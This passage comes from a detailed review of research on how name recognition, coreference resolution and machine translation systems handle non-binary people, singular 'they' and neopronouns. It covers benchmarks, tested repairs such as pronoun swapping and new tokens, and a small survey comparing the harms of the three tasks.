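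Third, Jourdan and colleagues listed the inclusive forms in the instruction but told the models to use them "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise to choose the masculine or feminine. They added this restriction because the models had been making every sentence neutral. So the models could evidently produce the forms, but used them even where they weren't appropriate.

To find out why the models failed, Jourdan and colleagues looked at 246 sentences with singular "they". The possible translations differ in a useful way, as this invented example shows. The English is "The nurse promised they would stay", where "they" is the nurse:

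| French for "promised they would stay" | How the system read "they" | Gender in the French |
|---|---|---|
| *a promis qu'ils resteraient* | Several people | Masculine |
| *a promis qu'il resterait* | One person | Masculine |
| *a promis qu'iel resterait* | One person | Neutral |
| *a promis de rester* | One person | None, as there is no pronoun |

The first translation gets the meaning of the English wrong. The second gets it right but assigns a gender. The fourth is neutral without a new pronoun, which ordinary French sometimes allows.

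Gemma 2 mostly made the first kind of error. Even with the extra instructions, it used a plural pronoun in nearly half of the sentences, and the other models often did worse. Jourdan and colleagues conclude that the problem starts with interpreting the English, before French grammar matters. They concede that "they" could be plural in some, but not most, of their sentences. Older coreference systems also tended to treat "they" as plural in the WinoNB test. But the four models Jourdan and colleagues tested are small or date from 2024, so the plural error may be rarer in the leading systems of 2026.

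### Knowing when to be neutral, and doing it

In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues tested neutral rewording. Their benchmark, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages: Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. Half of the English sentences give someone's gender, for example with "Mr" or "she", so the correct translation is gendered. The rest give no gender, so the correct translation is neutral. The researchers instructed the models to avoid new word endings.

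Professional translators wrote the neutral versions. "Pensioners are in favour" has a masculine noun in the original Italian, *i pensionati*, and one neutral version is *le persone in pensione* ("retired people"). *Persone* is grammatically feminine, but it refers to people of any gender. One Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que* ("There are pensioners who"), which avoids the masculine article but turns a claim about pensioners in general into a claim about some of them. When three translators reworded the same sentences, their versions were all identical only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language, so a test can't simply compare a translation with one correct answer. Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each translation was neutral, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 92% of the time.

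The five models in the main experiment first labelled each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translated it. They labelled well, with average F1 scores of 88 to 94, and translated the gendered sentences reliably. They were much less consistent at producing neutral translations, especially into Italian and Greek. After labelling a sentence neutral, many of them wrote a gendered translation more than half the time. Qwen 2.5, the largest model at 72 billion parameters, did best overall, and instructions with explicit guidelines helped.

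This suggests a problem with producing the target language, since the models had apparently recognised that the source gave no gender. That recognition may be shallow, though. Savoldi and colleagues analysed which parts of the input influenced Qwen 2.5's labels and found that the model relied on words like "he" and "she", and labelled a sentence neutral if it found none. This is enough for mGeNTE, whose neutral sentences never contain such clues, but success there wouldn't show that a model can tell that "they" refers to River in a text about River.

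The problem didn't show up in general translation quality either. The Italian translations averaged 0.95 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure, about as high as the Spanish and German ones.

### Coreference tests turned into translation tests

The best-known test of gender in translation, WinoMT, is adapted from coreference tests. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced it in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, combining the Winogender and WinoBias schemas into a set of 3,888 sentences. One sentence is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure." A correct Spanish translation is *La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento*.

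The Spanish pronoun *le* has no gender, so the noun, *doctora*, has to show that the doctor is a woman. To choose *doctora*, the system must first work out that "her" refers to the doctor. The test translates each sentence, finds the translated noun with software that matches words across the two languages, and checks whether the noun's gender agrees with the English pronoun. Spanish has both *doctor* and *doctora*, so a wrong choice can't be due to a missing word. If the system writes *el doctor*, Spanish readers can't tell that the doctor was a woman.

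The correct translation also makes the nurse a woman (*la enfermera*), although the English doesn't give the nurse's gender. WinoMT checks only the noun that the pronoun refers to, so such guesses don't affect the score.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial and two academic translation systems and found significant gender bias in all of them, across all eight target languages. Like coreference systems, they were more accurate when a pronoun fitted the stereotype for an occupation.

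*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) used WinoMT to test three language models, each with 7 billion parameters, on translation from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on translation data, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow instructions.

Ordinary accuracy can mislead because a system that makes every noun masculine gets about half the sentences right without using the pronouns. Manna and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, counting a pair only if the model got both sentences right. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the librarian should be *la bibliotecaria*, and with "he" it should be *il bibliotecario*. The researchers also replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender the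 models use by default.

| Model | Correct with "he" | Correct with "she" | Both sentences correct | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Even TowerInstruct followed the pronoun in only about a third of the pairs, slightly less often than mBART, an older translation system, at 38.5%. TowerInstruct improved with "she" but got worse with "he", so the improvement reflects a weaker masculine default as well as better use of the pronoun.

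The last column shows a tendency in the translations, not an error rate, because Italian writers traditionally use the masculine for people of unknown gender. The figures also leave out translations in which the software detected no gender, so they don't count successful neutral translations.

WinoMT itself can't reward neutral translations into Italian either. According to *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020), it contains 1,826 male, 1,822 female and 240 neutral sentences. The neutral ones are presumably Winogender's sentences with "they", of which there are exactly 240. TowerInstruct's overall accuracy was 58.6%, and the male and female sentences alone account for all of it:

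(1,826 × 0.729 + 1,822 × 0.520) ÷ 3,888 = 58.6%

So practically none of the 240 neutral sentences counted as correct. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two models and for three older systems in the comparison. This is probably because the software can label Italian nouns only as masculine or feminine, and the test counts a noun as an error when its gender isn't detected. The result reflects this limit of the test rather than how the models translate "they".

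WinoMT has other weaknesses. Its sentences are artificial, and *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* itself warns that developers could easily tune a system to them. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, object that a single sentence often doesn't make clear who a pronoun refers to. "The nurse finished his work" seems to be about a male nurse, but if the previous sentence was "The technician left early", "his" could mean the technician's.

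Newer systems still make these errors at least sometimes. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" into Italian as the feminine *la governante* although the English pronoun was "he", and "farmer" as the masculine *il contadino* although the pronoun was "she". These examples, which Manna and colleagues give as illustrations, don't show how often such errors happen.

Another kind of test checks whether readers of a translation can still tell people apart. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used English texts such as one in which an architect thinks that "her" day is going well and then discusses "her" career. The researchers had four models, including the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM, translate the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and people then counted how many individuals each translation mentioned. Good scores for translation quality did not correspond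 to accurate counts. The texts used only "he" and "she", so the study did not test how much harder the task would be with "they" or "xe".

### From languages without "he" and "she"

WinoMT starts with an English pronoun and checks the gender of a noun in the translation. Zahraei and Emami reversed the direction by testing translation into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani, which each use one pronoun for both "he" and "she". Their dataset has 3,950 short texts, each about a man and a woman. GPT-4 generated 3,436 of them, which the researchers checked by hand and edited where necessary, and four annotators wrote the other 514.

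In 1,567 of the texts, the context shows who the pronoun refers to. An Indonesian example introduces an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, then says that *dia* often prepares food in zero gravity. *Dia* must refer to the uncle, but Google Translate and GPT-4 both wrote "she", probably because chefs are associated with food. English has the right word, "he", so the error comes from linking the pronoun to the wrong person.

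In the other texts, the context doesn't settle whether the pronoun should be "he" or "she", which is a problem because English usually marks gender in such sentences. Some of these texts invite a stereotype, such as "Sally and Adam are rivals. [He or she] runs faster", and others, like the one about the duke and duchess, don't.

| | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Context settles it: correct | 55.5% | 89.3% |
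| Context settles it: wrote "he" | 85.2% | 54.3% |
| Stereotype possible: wrote "he" | 75.3% | 60.2% |
| Stereotype possible: wrote "she" | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| Open: wrote "he" | 68.2% | 49.9% |
| Open: wrote "she" | 29.1% | 32.4% |

In texts where the context determines the pronoun, "he" is correct about 52% of the time, so Google Translate's accuracy of 55.5% is barely better than always writing "he". GPT-4 used the context well and chose "he" about as often as was correct. But when the context didn't determine the pronoun, it still tended to choose "he", so better coreference resolution had not removed this default.

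Stereotypes strengthened that default. In texts about leadership, Google Translate wrote "he" 5.9 times as often as "she", and GPT-4 did so 4.3 times as often. In texts about traits usually associated with women, the ratios were 2.8 for Google Translate and 1.5 for GPT-4.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 36% overall, but that figure is misleading. Where the context doesn't settle the answer, Zahraei and Emami accepted only "one" as correct, as in "The duke and duchess are on tour, one likes photography." They rejected "they" because readers could take it to mean both people. The experiments with Alex and Liz showed that this is a real risk, but few English writers would use "one" this way, and there was no reason for a model to do so. GPT-4 wrote "they" in about 13% of these texts and "one" in about 2%. Nearly all of its 36% comes from the texts that have a definite answer.

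### Names as clues to gender

Sometimes a name is the only possible clue to gender, as in Saunders and Olsen's example "Taylor is an engineer". In German, Taylor can be an *Ingenieur* (masculine), an *Ingenieurin* (feminine) or, with a newer form, an *Ingenieur\*in*. Saunders and Olsen consider it unreliable and exclusionary to infer gender from the name, whereas Wang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a system should do so when it has no other information. Even a full name may not be enough, since the actor Taylor Lautner, who uses "he", is married to a woman who is now also called Taylor Lautner.

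Name recognition can find "Taylor" and coreference resolution can link it to "engineer", but neither can determine whether the German translation should use the masculine "Ingenieur" or the feminine "Ingenieurin".

Saunders and Olsen also examined what systems learn about names from their training data. They searched translated film subtitles and European Parliament debates for English sentences that contain a name and have a gendered word near that name in the French, German or Spanish translation. More than 80% of these English sentences had no "he" or "she" to indicate the gender.

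In samples of sentences containing both a name and a gendered word, the word referred to the named person only 20% to 32% of the time. A system trained on this text can still learn to associate the name with that gender. In the French subtitles, for example, "John" occurs with masculine words 2.2 times as often as with feminine ones, so the name may lead the system to use masculine forms even for words unrelated to John.

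Saunders and Olsen compared two ways of finding names, spaCy's NER system and a much simpler rule that picks out any capitalised word that appears unchanged in both the English and the translation. In the English–French subtitles, the rule flagged 43% of sentence pairs, while spaCy found a person's name in 19%. Of 100 pairs that spaCy had not flagged, 34 contained a name, compared with none of 100 that the rule had not flagged.

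The simple rule also produces more false alarms. In the parliamentary debates, which mention many countries and organisations, only 22% to 41% of the pairs it flagged contained a person's name, compared with 81% to 86% for spaCy. The rule works only between languages that use capital letters and leave names unchanged, so it would fail for English and Chinese. But it doesn't depend on having seen a name before, so it would find "River" as easily as "John", provided the translator had kept the name rather than using the French word for a river.

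## Which repairs have been tested, and what do they fix?

If a system fails on a pronoun because its training data doesn't contain it, the obvious repair is to add it. *Transforming Dutch* (van Boven, Du and Nguyen, 2024) compared this repair, in Dutch coreference, with removing all pronouns of that kind from the training data.

### Swapping pronouns in Dutch

Dutch has two fairly new gender-neutral pronouns, *hen* and *die*, which mean the same thing. *Hen* won a 2016 vote held by a Dutch transgender organisation, but non-binary people now use both. Both words also have older uses, *hen* as the plural "them" and *die* as "that" or "who". As gender-neutral pronouns, they take a singular verb, as in *hen is afgestudeerd* ("they have graduated").

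The researchers trained a coreference system on SoNaR-1, a collection of 861 Dutch documents. It contains *die* 7,282 times and *hen* 290 times, but never as a pronoun for one person. They made four copies of the test documents that differed only in whether the pronoun was *hij* ("he"), *zij* ("she"), *hen* or *die*. In all four, they replaced names with numbered tags and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that no other word would conflict with the pronoun.

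The system's LEA score was 51.3 with *hij* and 48.4 with *die*. LEA covers every mention, and most mentions aren't third-person pronouns, so the researchers also measured the share of these pronouns that the system grouped with at least one correct antecedent. That share was 88.4% with *hij* and only 57.5% with *die*.

For the first repair, they swapped the pronouns in the training documents, using *hen* in half of them and *die* in the other half. For the second, they replaced the pronouns with placeholders for subject, object and possessive. They hoped the system would learn to recognise a pronoun by its position in the sentence, whatever its spelling. They used each repair to train a new system and to give the existing one extra training. The last column of the table shows results for six neopronouns, such as *dee* and *zem*, that were in neither version of the training data.

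| Training | *hij* | *zij* | *hen* | *die* | Unseen neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 88.4% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Placeholders, new system | 76.5% | 82.8% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Placeholders, extra training | 89.3% | 88.8% | 72.9% | 57.2% | 49.6% |
| Swapped pronouns, new system | 86.9% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 51.7% |
| Swapped pronouns, extra training | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 53.4% |

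Swapping almost closed the gap, and extra training worked at least as well as training from scratch. The LEA score on the unaltered test documents fell only slightly, from 55.6 to 55.2.

Placeholders did not help with *hen* and made little difference to *die*. A likely reason is that the system learned to handle the placeholder, but the test documents contained real pronouns. In English, Lauscher and colleagues got good results with placeholders only when the test documents also contained them. To use that method on ordinary text, a program would first have to find and replace the pronouns, and finding them is a large part of the problem.

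Swapping needed very little data. In a separate run, seven documents, three or four for each pronoun, raised the score from 78.8% to 85.1% for *hen* and from 65.8% to 78.4% for *die*. With 62 documents, the scores were 88.6% and 85.4%. Björklund and Devinney had found something similar for the Swedish pronoun *hen* in 2023. The gap in their software, which labelled words by part of speech, disappeared once 2% of the training sentences contained the pronoun.

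The gain hardly carried over to pronouns the system had not seen. Van Boven and colleagues write in their abstract that the method's success extends to "previously unseen neopronouns", but this is true only after the system has trained on a few documents that contain them. Training on three documents for each neopronoun raised the average from 49.7% to 67.3%, and training on 15 raised it to 84.5%.

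How much a neopronoun needed this repair depended on its form. Before the repair, *zhij*, a blend of *zij* and *hij*, scored 84.6%, while *zem*, which looks least like an existing pronoun, scored 35.7%.

These tests don't show how the system would handle writing by or about non-binary people, because the documents were about people whom the original writers called "he" or "she", with the names removed. The pronoun measure also leaves out plural pronouns, so it can't detect a system that has learned to read *hen* as one person too often. A serious problem of this kind, however, would probably have caused a larger drop in the score on the unaltered documents.

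### Training on more varied names

For names, new training data also helped on examples the system had not seen. Xiao and colleagues further trained two of the systems they had tested on hospital notes: spaCy, which had missed the most names, and NeuroNER, which its developers had already trained on medical records.

They varied both the text and the names. The text came from either medical records or Wikipedia. The names were either 160 diverse names, ten from each of their 16 sets, or 160 very popular names from outside those sets. Each version had 1,000 training texts. The test notes used the other ten names from each set, so none of them appeared in this training data for either system.

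In the table, the popularity gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between the recall for each group of names (popular, less popular and rare) and the recall for all three groups together.

| Extra training | spaCy: recall | spaCy: popularity gap | NeuroNER: recall | NeuroNER: popularity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 2.5 | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| Medical text, diverse names | 95.0% | 0.5 | 97.8% | 1.2 |
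| Medical text, popular names | 73.7% | 12.7 | 86.5% | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia, diverse names | 83.0% | 4.9 | 94.3% | 3.1 |
| Wikipedia, popular names | 49.2% | 32.6 | 77.7% | 32.4 |

Extra training on medical text with diverse names cut the share of names spaCy missed from 38% to 5%. Extra training with popular names made NeuroNER worse, presumably because it came to rely on a short list of familiar names.

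The effect on group gaps was more mixed. NeuroNER's racial gap, measured the same way, fell from 4.4 points to 1.9, but spaCy's fell only from 2.7 to 2.4, a change within the margin of error. The gender gap rose slightly in both systems, from 0.3 to 1.2 points in spaCy and from 0.5 to 0.7 in NeuroNER. Since spaCy's recall rose by almost 33 points, every group in its test still gained a great deal.

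The test names were new to the systems, but they came from the same sets as the diverse training names, which made the test easier. The result makes it plausible that training on names such as "Moss" would help a system find "River", but the experiment included neither a group of chosen names nor single letters like the "A" in "A Boyd".

### Rewriting text with singular "they"

Developers who want training data with singular "they" can collect it or produce it from existing text. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that rewrites existing text this way. It turns "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" into "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up."

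A simple find-and-replace can't do this reliably. "Her" becomes "their" in "her pen" but "them" in "belongs to her". Verbs are a problem too, because "grows" has to change while "is" stays the same, as its subject is the dream. The program therefore works in three steps:

1. It replaces words that always change in the same way, such as "he" and "fireman".
2. It analyses the grammar of the sentence to find verbs whose subject is "he" or "she", and makes them plural.
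3. Where a pronoun has two possible replacements, it tries both and keeps the sentence that the language model GPT-2 finds more probable.

The researchers ran the program on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a neural model on the results. They tested both on 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news, film quotes and jokes, which people had rewritten by hand. The measure was word error rate:

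word error rate = (words to replace + words to delete + words to insert) ÷ words in the correct version

For example, the program turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark". One of the ten words, "dances", is wrong, so the error rate is 10%.

Over the whole test, the program's word error rate was 0.63% and the neural model's was 0.99%. These rates are low partly because most words in a sentence don't need to change. Leaving every sentence as it was would have given an error rate of only 12.4%. The program removed about 95% of those errors and the model about 92%. Both made more mistakes on sentences about women, partly because "her" is ambiguous. Nearly half of the model's mistakes involved spaces, emojis and other symbols rather than grammar.

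Sun and colleagues limited the task to sentences about one person, which avoids the hardest part of coreference. An invented sentence with two people, "Ana told Ben that she had lost his keys", would become "Ana told Ben that they had lost their keys", which no longer makes clear who lost the keys or who owned them. A program that changed only Ana's pronouns would first have to work out which pronouns referred to her.

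One objection to using "they" as the only alternative is that a dataset with "he", "she" and rewritten "they" can reduce non-binary people to a single third category, whatever pronouns they use. A system trained on it would still not have seen "xe". Rewriting a real person's "he" as "they" can also misgender him. Sun and colleagues don't recommend "they" for everyone and write that models should also learn forms such as "ze". The method could insert other pronouns, so the objection applies more to how it is used than to the method itself.

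The paper tests only the rewritten sentences. It doesn't train a coreference or translation system on them, so the low error rate is not evidence that such a system would be less biased. The Dutch experiment, which used similar rewriting, is better evidence that it would.

### Giving "xe" its own tokens

Training a language model on new text may not be enough, because its tokeniser splits most forms of a rare pronoun into several tokens. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of the text and the tokeniser separately. They further trained Pythia, a family of small open models, on Wikipedia biographies in which they had changed some of the pronouns to "xe". Some versions kept the original tokeniser, while others had a new token for each form, such as "xem" and "xir".

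The researchers also compared adjusting the whole model during training with adjusting only the vectors that represent its tokens. The idea behind the second method was that the model had already learned how English pronouns work and only had to learn that "xe" is one.

The table gives the share of test sentences in which the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose the stated pronoun. In the retrained versions, "xe" replaced 10% of the pronouns.

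| Version | "He" | "She" | "Xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 96.8% | 71.6% | 0.7% |
| Original tokens, whole model | 89.6% | 86.1% | 14.5% |
| New tokens, whole model | 94.8% | 83.5% | 37.8% |
| Original tokens, vectors only | 86.5% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| New tokens, vectors only | 85.0% | 72.2% | 53.6% |

With the same text and type of training, new tokens raised the score for "xe" by 23 to 37 points compared with the original tokens. They also helped the model treat "xe" as a pronoun rather than a noun. Before further training, the model preferred an ungrammatical sentence with a word like "the" or "those" before "xe" 85% of the time. After training the whole model, this rate fell to 27% with the new tokens but was 89% with the original ones.

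The best score for "xe", 58.4%, came from a version in which half the pronouns were "xe". In that version, "he" fell to 77.5% and "she" to 58.2%. Ovalle and colleagues consider some loss on common pronouns acceptable if it helps the people whom the model serves worst, but they leave those affected to decide how much. Even the best score for "xe" is modest, since a model guessing among only the three sets of pronouns for which the paper gives results would score 33%.

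The repaired models also made grammatical errors. When the researchers tested whether the model preferred the right form of "xe", such as "xe" rather than "xem" as a subject, both versions in the table that had new tokens were wrong more than half the time. A model could therefore choose the right set of pronouns and still be likely to use the wrong form.

Larger models started with higher scores, so they could lose more. The largest, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 32.2% on a set of science questions before further training. With new tokens, it scored 24.9% after the whole model was trained further and 28.8% after only the vectors were. Losses were similar with the original tokens, so they probably came from the further training rather than the new tokens.

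The Dutch results suggest that keeping a pronoun as a single token isn't enough on its own. *Hen*, *die*, *hij* and *zij* are all single tokens in the Dutch system, so splitting can't explain its original gap. Among the six neopronouns, those made of more pieces tended to improve faster. The slowest was *zem*, a single token. It may be in the multilingual vocabulary because it is a word in other languages, such as Slovak, where it means "earth". In that case, training has to override an existing meaning, as with the English "co". Six pronouns are too few to settle how splitting affects improvement.

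### Showing the model examples

Worked examples in a prompt need no retraining, so people can use them even with commercial models. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the examples never used the same name, sentence template or pronoun as the test case. A model that had to use "xe" was therefore given correct uses of other pronouns but none of "xe". It improved by learning to follow the stated pronouns, so the method should also work for newly invented ones.

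More examples did not always improve accuracy. On neopronouns, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 6.7% without examples to 45.4% with six, then fell to 30.5% with 20. OPT also peaked with six, at 38.8%. Only LLaMA did best with 20. On "they", examples lowered accuracy for both LLaMA and OPT. OPT's accuracy dropped from 94.2% to about 69%, regardless of the number of examples.

The 2025 results in *Do They Understand Them?* show the same unevenness in newer models. Examples raised Qwen-Turbo's accuracy on forms like "xyrs" and "hers" from 34.2% to 68.4%, but lowered it on forms like "xem" and "him" from 91.5% to 75.0%. They also lowered its score on "co" from 73.1% to 54.8%. GPT-4o had little room to improve, except on forms like "xemself", where its accuracy rose from 90.4% to 98.7%.

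Examples can't supply pronouns that the text never gives, and these tests don't show whether they help a model keep two people apart.

### Switching off gendered neurons

A newer approach changes the model while it generates text. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or neutral sentences. When they asked the model to rewrite sentences in one of these forms, they switched off the neurons associated with the other two.

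They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two datasets each. If the method works, the share of words of the requested kind should stay the same or rise, and the other two shares should fall. For feminine and masculine rewriting, the requested share rose in all eight tests. For neutral rewriting, it rose in only one of four:

| Model and dataset | Change in share of neutral words (percentage points) |
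|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 0.00 |

Even the one increase amounts to only about one more neutral word in every 450. In the same test, an older method raised the share of neutral words by 5.81 points and the share of feminine words by only 0.06. You et al. prefer their own method because it causes fewer unwanted changes, but the older one increased neutral wording much more. Word counts don't measure the quality of the resulting sentences.

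Human ratings were more favourable. Two people judged 200 rewritten sentences with and without the intervention. According to one rater, it raised the share with the requested gender from 85% to 99%; according to the other, from 87% to 94%. The second rater also found that fewer sentences kept their meaning (86%, down from 93%), while the first saw no loss. These figures combine all three forms, so they don't show how well the neutral form worked.

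"Neutral" here means words such as "they", "person" and "firefighter". The method has no category for "xe", and the user has to specify the form. It could make a model's wording less gendered, but it doesn't help the model identify which form a person uses.

### The failures that remain

Retraining works best on a pronoun or a type of name that developers already know is missing. A familiar word with a competing meaning is harder to fix. None of these experiments repeats the choice between Riley and the paramedics after a repair, so it is unknown whether more examples of singular "they" would make a coreference system use the end of the sentence. The Dutch success with *hen* is encouraging, but Dutch grammar provides more clues. The older *hen* is never a subject, and the new one takes a singular verb, whereas English "they" takes the same verb for one person as for several.

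The repairs also do not deal with text that contains someone's deadname or the wrong pronouns. A system can link these to the right person and still pass them on to a summary. In translation, a system that interprets "they" correctly must still choose between neutral wording and a new form such as *iel*.

Most of the evidence also comes from text that researchers altered or generated. Van Boven and colleagues recommend building a Dutch equivalent of GICoref, with real writing by or about transgender people, and involving trans and non-binary people in the design of future repairs.

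## Is machine translation the most harmful of the three?

The claim that translation does the most serious harm is based on average ratings from the 19 people who answered the survey by Dev and colleagues. The margins are narrow, and the way the survey presented the tasks may have favoured that result.

### How the survey worked

For their survey, Dev and colleagues used social media and mailing lists to recruit non-binary people who already knew something about AI. Most of the 19 respondents were researchers, software engineers or students. All but two were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and 12 lived in the United States. They took part anonymously and without pay, and could skip any question. Dev and colleagues planned the survey as the first in a series, mainly to test its design, and they warn that the sample severely limits the conclusions.

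For each task, respondents tried software, described any harms they could see or imagine, and rated their severity. A rating of 1 meant no impact on people's lives, 3 a noticeable negative effect and 5 a significant hindrance. Respondents used two online AllenNLP demonstrations for NER and coreference. For translation, they used Google Translate, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text mentions only AllenNLP. They also ranked the three tasks against each other.

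### What respondents feared

The main worry about translation was that a system would pick a gender by stereotype when the original text gives none, and so turn every nurse into "she". One respondent cited a French sentence about two women that Google Translate rendered as "she and his wife got married yesterday", apparently because it treated anyone with a wife as a man. Another cited the Thai word *kathoey*, an accepted term for trans people in Thailand. Its usual English translation, "ladyboy", would deeply offend that respondent.

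Those are representational harms. The table shows some of the allocational harms that respondents described:

| Task | Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| NER | Misses a chosen name | A CV scanner rejects the applicant, or a medical or government website shuts the person out |
| Coreference | Reads "they" as a group | A fund that supports only individuals turns the applicant down |
| Coreference | Fills in "he" or "she" on a lease | The tenant has to sign an incorrect statement or lose the home |
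| Translation | Uses male terms for a patient who could be pregnant | Nobody asks about pregnancy before prescribing a drug |
| Translation | Mistranslates evidence | The person is refused a visa or wrongly convicted |

Respondents imagined these cases, but something close to the visa example has happened. An article from the news site Rest of World, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, describes an Afghan refugee who told US interviewers that she had gone through an event alone. A translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, which suggested that other people were with her, and a court denied her asylum because the two accounts didn't match.

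The error concerned number rather than gender, and nothing in the article suggests that the refugee was non-binary. But a system that reads singular "they" as plural makes the same kind of mistake, and could create a similar contradiction in a non-binary person's statement. The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) also reports that translation apps have turned asylum seekers' names into months of the year. Because this is a failure of name recognition inside a translation system, the harms of the three tasks are hard to separate.

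### How small the differences are

Dev and colleagues published the percentage of people who chose each rating, but no averages. The table shows these percentages converted back into numbers of people, and the means are calculated from those numbers.

| | Rated 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | People | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Representational harm** | | | | | | | |
| NER | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 2.94 |
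| Coreference | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 3.35 |
| Translation | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 3.71 |
| **Allocational harm** | | | | | | | |
| NER | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 3.06 |
| Coreference | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 3.29 |
| Translation | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 3.53 |

Machine translation has the highest mean rating for both allocational and representational harm, but a few raters could have changed that. If four of the 14 people who rated coreference resolution for allocational harm had each scored it one point higher, it would have ranked first. For representational harm, six people doing the same would have produced a tie.

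The largest gap is translation's 0.76-point lead over NER on representational harm. It is a little over twice its standard error, a measure of how much a difference would typically vary by chance in samples of this size. Translation's other three leads are about one standard error or less, which is weak evidence of a real difference. This calculation treats the ratings for each task as if they came from different people. Comparing each person's own ratings would be more precise, but Dev and colleagues did not publish individual answers.

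In the rankings, respondents had to order the tasks by the harm each could do in its "worst realistic use case". Eighteen people did so for representational harm and 17 for allocational harm:

| | NER | Coreference | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational: ranked most harmful | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Representational: ranked least harmful | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Allocational: ranked most harmful | 6 | 4 | 7 |
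| Allocational: ranked least harmful | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Machine translation was ranked first more often than either other task, by 42.1% of the 19 respondents for representational harm and 36.8% for allocational harm. In both cases, most of those who gave a ranking put another task first, and for allocational harm NER was only one vote behind. If 17 people each picked one of the three tasks at random, at least one task would get seven or more votes 87% of the time, and seven is the number translation received for allocational harm.

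NER came second in that ranking despite having the lowest mean rating, because opinions about it were divided. Six people thought it was the most harmful task and seven thought it was the least. The two groups may have had different uses in mind. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) observes that the harms in the survey arise from how people use a system's output, and a missed name does more damage when it leads an employer to reject a CV than when it affects a search engine's results.

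### Was the comparison fair?

Google Translate is a finished product that many respondents had probably used for years, while the AllenNLP demonstrations only show labels and links on a web page. To rate the harm of a wrong link, respondents first had to think of a product that depends on it, whereas a wrong pronoun in a translation already appears in the finished output. This difference alone could make translation seem more harmful.

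The wording of the task descriptions may also have affected the answers. In the paper's appendix, the descriptions of NER and coreference are neutral, with examples about Microsoft and a university. The description of translation warns that systems may impose incorrect pronouns, which can misgender and exclude non-binary people. The paper doesn't make clear whether respondents saw this passage. If they did, they were given an example of harm for only one task, although Dev and colleagues wanted to avoid leading questions. Respondents also mentioned this harm most often for translation. They could easily have thought of it themselves, since translations that make nurses female and doctors male were already a familiar example.

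The order of the questions may also have influenced the ratings. The published questionnaire covers NER first, then coreference, then translation, and the mean ratings for both kinds of harm rise in that order. Respondents may have become better at thinking of harms as they went along. A new survey could check this by shuffling the tasks.

The survey's sample may have led it to understate the harm from machine translation. Respondents pointed out that non-binary people who are less fluent in a country's language use translation more and so encounter its errors more often. The survey would largely have missed these people because it sampled AI-literate English speakers, most of them living in the United States.

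### Why error rates can't settle it

Benchmarks seem to offer a more objective comparison, and by their figures coreference would be the worst of the three. SpanBERT misread personal singular "they" in 93% of the WinoNB sentences, while Amazon's tool missed 32% of the names without a strong link to one gender. The commercial translators that Lauscher and colleagues tested chose a gendered pronoun in 56% of the cases where they translated "xe" or "ey".

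But the percentages count different things: sentences, names and translated pronouns. Each also depends on how hard the test is, as SpanBERT's much better results on WinoPron show. Even a perfectly matched set of tests would leave out most of what determines harm, which is roughly

expected harm = texts about the group × error rate × share of errors with consequences × severity of those consequences

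Suppose, using invented numbers, that a CV parser handles 1,000 applications from people with unusual names and misses 30% of the names. If one miss in ten leads to a lost interview, 30 people lose interviews. Suppose also that a translation app handles 100,000 sentences about non-binary people and misgenders someone in 60% of them, but only one error in 10,000 affects a decision. That makes 60,000 cases of misgendering and six affected decisions. The parser does more allocational harm and the app more representational harm, and neither result follows from the error rates alone.

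Researchers have hardly begun to measure the other terms for non-binary people, so any comparison has to rely on rougher evidence about where people encounter each task and what they can do about its errors.

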